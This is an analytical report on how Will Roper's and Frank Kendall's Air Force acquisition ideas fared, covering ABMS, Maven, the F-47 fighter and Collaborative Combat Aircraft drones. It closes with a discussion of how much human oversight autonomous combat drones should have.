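At a February 2026 panel recorded in AFA's *DAF Battle Network* (2026), Bryan Tipton, the office's chief engineer, said JADC2 as a whole was too broad a goal to evaluate. His team instead measures progress in a way close to what Kendall had asked for. It imagines demanding future battles and breaks them into "mission threads", sequences of steps that lead to a result, such as a satellite passing a target to an aircraft that can shoot. If a new fighter is due in a certain year, the team can schedule tests to check that planners, intelligence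 analysts and targeting systems will be ready for it.

GAO has now closed all four of its 2020 recommendations as implemented, though the last of the work took until August 2025:

| What GAO asked for | What the Air Force did |
|---|---|
| Technology plan | Assessed the readiness of critical technologies in September 2023 and supplied six more acquisition strategies a year later |
| Cost estimate | Documented estimates for all current ABMS efforts by July 2024 |
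| Affordability analysis | Updated the cost estimate in July 2025 and said it would fund only work that fits each year's budget |
| Clear authority | Set out roles in a November 2020 memo and a March 2021 briefing |

Roper had started to fix the question of authority himself, since his office issued the November 2020 memo. The affordability answer is the least satisfying, because Congress cannot tell from a yearly spending limit what the finished network will cost. But GAO accepted it, along with the Air Force's argument that iterative development lets the service switch to whatever users need most. Roper's team had made much the same argument in 2020, without the estimates.

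The Air Force also has a plan to close the gap between testing prototypes and buying them. It intends to develop future ABMS prototypes through a rapid acquisition process and prove each one in an operational setting before handing it to another program. But GAO reported in July 2026 that some weapon programs had entered rapid acquisition with technology that needed more time, which delayed delivery.

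ABMS is still a large budget line. The Air Force requested about $1.04 billion for it in fiscal 2026, according to HigherGov's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*, more than three times Roper's last request. Besides CBC2, its products include the Tactical Operations Center-Light, a portable command center that has supported US forces in the Horn of Africa. Other parts are much further from completion. L3Harris (2026) announced in May that the Air Force had chosen it to develop key features of the digital infrastructure that will carry ABMS data.

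### What Roper learned from Maven

Roper traces the need for that infrastructure to Maven, a program he started at the Strategic Capabilities Office. By late 2015 he was convinced that commercial image-recognition software could help military analysts, although the Pentagon's attempts at automatic target recognition in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s had all failed. He won approval for a $50 million trial, which grew to involve more than 3,000 people.

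Roper told CSIS in November 2024 that Maven was probably the project his office moved into wider use fastest, but that it ended up "hitting the wall" because the military lacked the data infrastructure it needed. "We didn't have the equivalent of the internet in the military," he said. He compared the effort to wanting to read the *Odyssey* without first learning Greek.

Roper said the Pentagon still had to finish building that infrastructure before it could use AI at the speed of war, and that "right now we can't". He expected each side to jam and deceive the other's algorithms, so engineers would have to collect data from the battlefield, including from uncrewed jets, retrain the software and send it back. He wanted the Pentagon to be able to change software in a day, but doubted it could match even the two-week cycles he had seen in Ukraine.

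Roper has a commercial interest in this diagnosis too, but the Air Force's recent work supports it. In June 2026 the service was still testing AI for battle management in an experiment called MASH (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*). A month later Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the ABMS cross-functional team, was looking for companies to help the service label its data with AI (Host, 2026, *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors for AI*). He also wanted to improve how data got from sensors to operators, which had been the goal of ABMS since 2019.

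The Maven story therefore supports Roper's aim, but it also supports his critics' case. If infrastructure has to come first, somebody has to decide how to label data, how much data the cloud must store and who can make every program follow the same rules. GAO found those questions largely unanswered in 2020, and more demonstrations would not have settled them.

His successors' more orderly approach has not been quick either. The Air Force hired five companies to help design the digital infrastructure in June 2022, six months late, and nearly four years passed before L3Harris announced that it had been selected. Roper was probably right to want short cycles but should not have started so many before deciding what they had to produce.

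## What became of his fighter and drone plans?

Frank Kendall thought short development cycles suited drones but not crewed fighters. In June 2022 he told an Air Force Association audience that the crewed aircraft in Next Generation Air Dominance (NGAD) was too complex for the Air Force to field a new version every five years or so, as Roper had wanted. He said he respected Roper, but "you have to be careful about where you apply those ideas", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kendall Dispenses With Roper's Quick NGAD Rhythm; System is Too Complex*.

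Kendall accepted that engineers could field something basic and then improve it by swapping modules, and he wanted the drones that would fly with NGAD to work that way. But he called developing an aircraft like the F-35, a generation better than the one it replaces, a "long, hard job", and he expected replacing the F-22 to be just as long and hard. He still wanted much faster technology updates for both.

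Roper told CSIS in 2024 that the Pentagon makes each new aircraft "as complex as we can possibly dream of" because it knows it won't build another for a generation. If he is right, a service that expected another fighter in five years could leave the hardest features for the next one. But the Air Force's requirements called for a full F-22 replacement, and buying that aircraft in smaller batches would not have made it simple.

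Kendall's history of the program also makes the secret demonstrator of 2020 look less like Roper's achievement. Kendall said that NGAD began in 2014 and that companies were under contract the next year to build experimental aircraft, or X-planes. In CSIS's *A Conversation with Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall* (January 2025), he added that he had got $1 billion into the budget for this work, which he called the Aerospace Innovation Initiative. Roper took over Air Force acquisition in 2018. If his demonstrator was one of these X-planes, as seems likely, it began under Kendall and may have taken as long as five years to fly.

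### The pause of 2024

In 2024 Kendall paused NGAD just before the Air Force had to commit to finishing the design and putting it into production. One of the two reasons he gave CSIS was money. The program needed at least another $20 billion for research and development, and each aircraft would cost several times as much as an F-35, so the service could afford only a few.

The other reason was that senior Air Force operators were no longer sure the design was what they needed. Kendall spent three or four months on a review with former chiefs of staff and other advisers. Most saw value in going ahead, partly to keep the industry alive, but thought the Air Force had to fund other priorities first. Earlier in the talk, Kendall had described threats that a new fighter would not remove: attacks on forward air bases, very long-range weapons aimed at refueling tankers, and Chinese satellites that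 could find targets for missiles.

The review also considered a cheaper fighter, more like a successor to the F-35, designed mainly to manage drones. Another option was to rely more on long-range strike. The Air Force could also have kept buying F-35s and concentrated on drones, but Kendall was "not quite ready" to give up on a new crewed aircraft. After the November election he left the decision to the incoming Trump administration, because that administration would have to carry it out.

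The pause gives both men some support. NGAD had become so ambitious that the Air Force could hardly afford it, which is what Roper said happens when a service builds a fighter once in a generation. But the Air Force was struggling to find the money to finish one design, and his Digital Century Series depended on paying for new ones repeatedly.

### What the F-47 keeps

In March 2025, President Trump announced that Boeing would develop the NGAD fighter as the F-47. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Awards Contract for Next Generation Air Dominance (NGAD) Platform, F-47* credited digital engineering and a government-owned architecture with making its development faster than that of earlier fighters. It also said X-planes had flown hundreds of hours over the previous five years.

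Two months later General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, told senators that the service had more control over the F-47 than over the F-35. "We guided a government reference architecture, so we own the mission systems," he said, Military Times (2025) reported. A reference architecture is a set of standards for how a system's parts fit together. Allvin expected this to make upgrades quicker and easier, the same argument Roper had made for open designs.

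The Air Force has dropped Roper's plan to buy fighters in small batches. It plans to buy at least 185 F-47s, enough to match the F-22 fleet and more than twice the 87 aircraft in each batch of Roper's worked example. Other companies may get to compete for upgrades, but Boeing has won the kind of large, rare fighter contract that Roper wanted to end. Boeing is spending billions of dollars to expand its St. Louis plant, according to *Full F-47 Production Line "Not Too Far Away"* (Trevithick, 2026).

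Kendall accepted the aim behind the small batches. He told CSIS that the Air Force could no longer buy an aircraft, wait for it to wear out and then replace it, and would have to keep buying to stay competitive. Roper had made much the same complaint. They disagreed about whether the Air Force could keep replacing crewed fighters in this way.

By July 2026 Boeing was producing test aircraft, and General Dale White, who oversees the program, said the first flight was on track for 2028. Stassis (2026) reported that the program had $3.45 billion for fiscal 2026 and that the Air Force had requested more than $5 billion for 2027. Aviation Week's *USAF* reported that the Air Force and Boeing were still finalizing the design in September.

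Whether this is fast depends on the starting date, as it did with the T-7A. A 2028 flight would come about three years after Boeing won the contract, but 13 years after companies started work on the X-planes and at least eight after Roper announced that a demonstrator had flown. The flight tests should also provide some evidence about digital engineering. *How The Groundwork For F-47 Flight Testing Is Being Laid* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force Test Center plans to combine real and digital testing, adjusting the mix as it goes. This plan is close to what Roper recommended in his last guidebook, and it does not treat "flying before you buy" as dead.

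### From Avatar to Skyborg

Roper's plans for drones began at the Strategic Capabilities Office, where he concluded that the United States could not fight China or Russia with expensive aircraft alone. He also wanted "attritable" aircraft, cheap enough that the military could accept losing some in combat, though it would try to reuse them. His office started a project called Skyborg in 2016, but its public affairs staff disliked the name, so it became Avatar.

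Roper wanted to separate the sensors, weapons and human decision-maker that a fighter carries in one airframe. He wanted drones to fly ahead of a crewed jet, rather than beside it like the "loyal wingman" other planners had imagined. The drones could find threats or carry weapons while a pilot farther back directed them. An enemy watching radar would not know whether a blip was a scout, a drone full of missiles or a real F-35, and would have to prepare for the worst.

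Meanwhile, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) was working on cheap airframes in its Low Cost Attritable Aircraft Technology program, which produced the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a drone built by Kratos. The Valkyrie can take off from a truck with the help of rockets. Its range is 3,000 miles, according to Aviation A2Z (2026).

Some senior Air Force officers disliked this. Roper told CSIS that they feared it would damage pilot culture. He recalled a meeting at which an F-22 pilot told the service's four-star generals that he wanted to stop flying and train AI instead, because he had joined the Air Force to do things nobody had done before. Roper says the pilot's remarks won the generals over, though this report includes no other account of the meeting.

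By then Roper was running Air Force acquisition, and he reused the name Skyborg for AFRL's shared autonomy program, which dealt only with the drones' "brains". In 2021, after he had left, AFRL flew Skyborg's software on two quite different drones, the Kratos UTAP-22 Mako and the General Atomics MQ-20 Avenger. The tests supported his main technical claim, that one set of software could work on aircraft from different companies.

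### What Collaborative Combat Aircraft inherited

Kendall turned these experiments into a purchase. In the fall of 2021 he ordered the Air Force to field uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) in large numbers. He later told CSIS that this was the achievement he would pick from his time in office. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Roper for CSIS, said in 2024 that CCA would spend more in the next two years than all its predecessors had spent in ten. Roper had supplied much of the concept but had not secured funding on that scale.

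The idea that carried over most clearly is the separation of software from airframe. In slides from 2025, the U.S. Air Force divided a drone's software into flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying, and mission autonomy, which decides how it carries out its task. The aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy, but another company can supply the mission autonomy. Both must follow the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a set of government-owned interface standards.

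By February 2026 the Air Force was using A-GRA on several companies' aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. It has also published A-GRA and a similar standard for mission systems. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* describes this as a way to avoid vendor lock-in. Roper had argued for government-owned interfaces for the same reason.

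It is much less clear whether Skyborg's code survived. Kendall said in 2022 that the new drones would rely on further development of Skyborg, AFRL said its work had informed the CCA software program, and Roper said Skyborg had "transitioned". None of these statements shows that the production aircraft will run any of the original code, and the Air Force now licenses its mission autonomy from private companies.

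The manufacturers are partly the same, since General Atomics built the Avenger and now builds one of the two CCA models. Kratos, which built the Valkyrie, did not win a place in the first round and kept developing versions of it for the Marine Corps. Roper praised the Skyborg team but did not say how many of its people had moved to CCA.

### Software sold separately

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for General Atomics' FQ-42 and the FQ-44 from Anduril, a younger defense company. The awards came four months early, and the service planned to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually field about 1,000. It had reopened the competition to all five original bidders before choosing the same two companies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. An FQ-42 prototype had crashed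 shortly after takeoff in April, and General Atomics resumed flights about six weeks later with a software fix.

The Air Force bought the mission autonomy software separately, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It can order software licenses for six years from a pool of six companies: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won funding for the first of two six-month contests, and the Air Force intends to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay a company's full license fee only if the software gives operators a combat capability they need.

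This is the fullest use so far of Roper's open architecture. If A-GRA works as intended, the Air Force can replace a drone's software while keeping the drone, and can buy that software from companies that don't build aircraft. Sustaining competition after 2027 will be harder, because the five companies that are not the main supplier will stay in the pool but may stop investing in their software if the Air Force rarely orders it.

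The service has also raised its production goals. It originally expected about 100 aircraft by 2029, and in March 2026 White said officials were reviewing that figure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward 'Scale'*. In September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink set a goal of at least 500 in service by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). That month the Air Force received an FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, according to Singsit's *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* (2026).

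Going from 150 aircraft at the end of 2030 to 500 at the end of 2032 would take about 175 deliveries a year, more than the roughly 150 F-35s that Allen said industry could build annually. Roper had warned that production would be the hard part. He wanted companies to design the factory first and then the best drone it could build in quantity, even if the drone performed less well. Anduril has taken a similar approach, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that it had spent two years refining its production system alongside the aircraft and had built prototypes with the tools it would use at full rate.

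### How cheap is cheap enough?

The early attritable aircraft program aimed for about $3 million per aircraft, and Roper told CSIS he thought industry could beat that price. Kendall later estimated that a CCA would cost about a third as much as an F-35, or $25 million to $30 million by Allen's calculation. The actual price is classified. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programs, said in June 2026 that the service was meeting or beating the one-third goal. *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Valkyrie has become more expensive too.

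| Aircraft | Price each |
|---|---|
| Early attritable aircraft, original goal | about $3 million |
| Valkyrie, November 2026 | $6 million to $8 million |
| CCA, implied by Kendall's estimate | $25 million to $30 million |
| FQ-42 and FQ-44, June 2026 | classified, roughly under $30 million |

The figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the aircraft do different jobs. Helfrich's figure is a ceiling, and it may not include all the software, because the Air Force buys mission autonomy separately. Even so, a CCA near that ceiling would cost about ten times the original goal and about four times as much as a Valkyrie. Losing ten of them would cost about as much as losing three F-35s, though no pilots would die.

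Roper welcomed CCA when Allen asked about it in 2024. He said the Air Force had needed it since 2016 and was wise to give it a separate identity, because Congress had kept cutting NGAD's budget while officials would not say whether they were building aircraft. He declined to judge the program from outside, but warned that requirements and costs tend to creep upward and said the Pentagon had to "kill the middle of the bathtub".

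The bathtub illustrates how Roper thought the military should spread its money, with many cheap drones at one end and a few superb aircraft that keep the American lead in stealth at the other. In the middle are aircraft that cost too much to lose but are not good enough to decide a battle. Roper feared that both ends would drift toward the middle as drones gained features and the best aircraft lost their advantage.

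Roper had wanted "more of a reusable weapon than an attritable airplane", cheap enough that an enemy would spend more fighting it than the United States had spent building it. CCA seems to fall short of that standard, since a $30 million drone almost certainly costs more than the missile that shoots it down. Allen and his colleague Isaac Goldston have also worried that the Air Force is "gold-plating" the aircraft, according to Asia Times.

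The best defense of the price is that the Air Force wants these drones to do more than Avatar's scouts. Meink expects them to fly many of the missions that crewed fighters fly now, and Roper himself said that a drone can be too cheap to be credible. Kendall wanted to spread sensors and weapons across a formation so that no single drone had to carry everything, as Avatar was also supposed to do. Outsiders can't tell whether the FQ-42 and FQ-44 balance price and capability well, because there is no public price and little performance data.

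The Air Force also seems to have doubts. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus* (Tirpak, 2025) reports that by late 2025 Meink was leaning toward a cheaper and less sophisticated second batch of CCA. That would move the program back toward Roper's approach.

### Who makes the decision?

Kendall and Roper disagree less about AI in combat than about fighters. In May 2024 Kendall flew in the X-62A, a modified F-16, while AI software controlled it. Eight months later, presenting a report on the Air Force of 2050, he told CSIS that machines would make decisions at their own speed and "humans will have to oversee". He said that fractions of a second already matter in air combat and that even the best pilots fall back on a few basic tasks when they have too much information.

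He also described a switch on the console of the Hawk missile battery he commanded in Europe in 1975. If he had turned it to "automatic", the battery would have shot down aircraft on its own. "We never, ever put that switch on automatic," he said. He thought the hardest problem the Air Force still had to solve would be how people and machines share decisions, especially decisions to kill.

Roper expected AI to be "very dupable" and thought this justified keeping a human in the loop "at least for the next chapter of history". But he predicted that the cycle of observing, deciding and acting would one day be so tight that "there can't be a human inside of it". He said people would scrutinize whether anyone was accountable for the lethal decisions that followed.

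These two predictions are hard to reconcile. If an enemy can fool the software, a person is most useful for catching the mistake, but in a fast enough fight the person has no time to catch it. Roper's plan to retrain algorithms with data from the battlefield would help only on later flights, after the deception had already worked. Kendall's flight in the X-62A does not resolve this conflict, because it was a test in which no enemy was trying to fool the software.

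Kendall's idea of oversight has the same gap. One way to fill it, as the Hawk switch suggests, could be for a person to decide in advance when and where a machine may fire, and then let it act. That keeps someone responsible, but they have to foresee when the machine could go wrong. The Air Force calls CCA "semi-autonomous" and wants the aircraft to carry out strikes with little direction from nearby pilots. More than 150 are due by the end of the decade, so the Air Force will have to decide how much direction is enough long before 2050.
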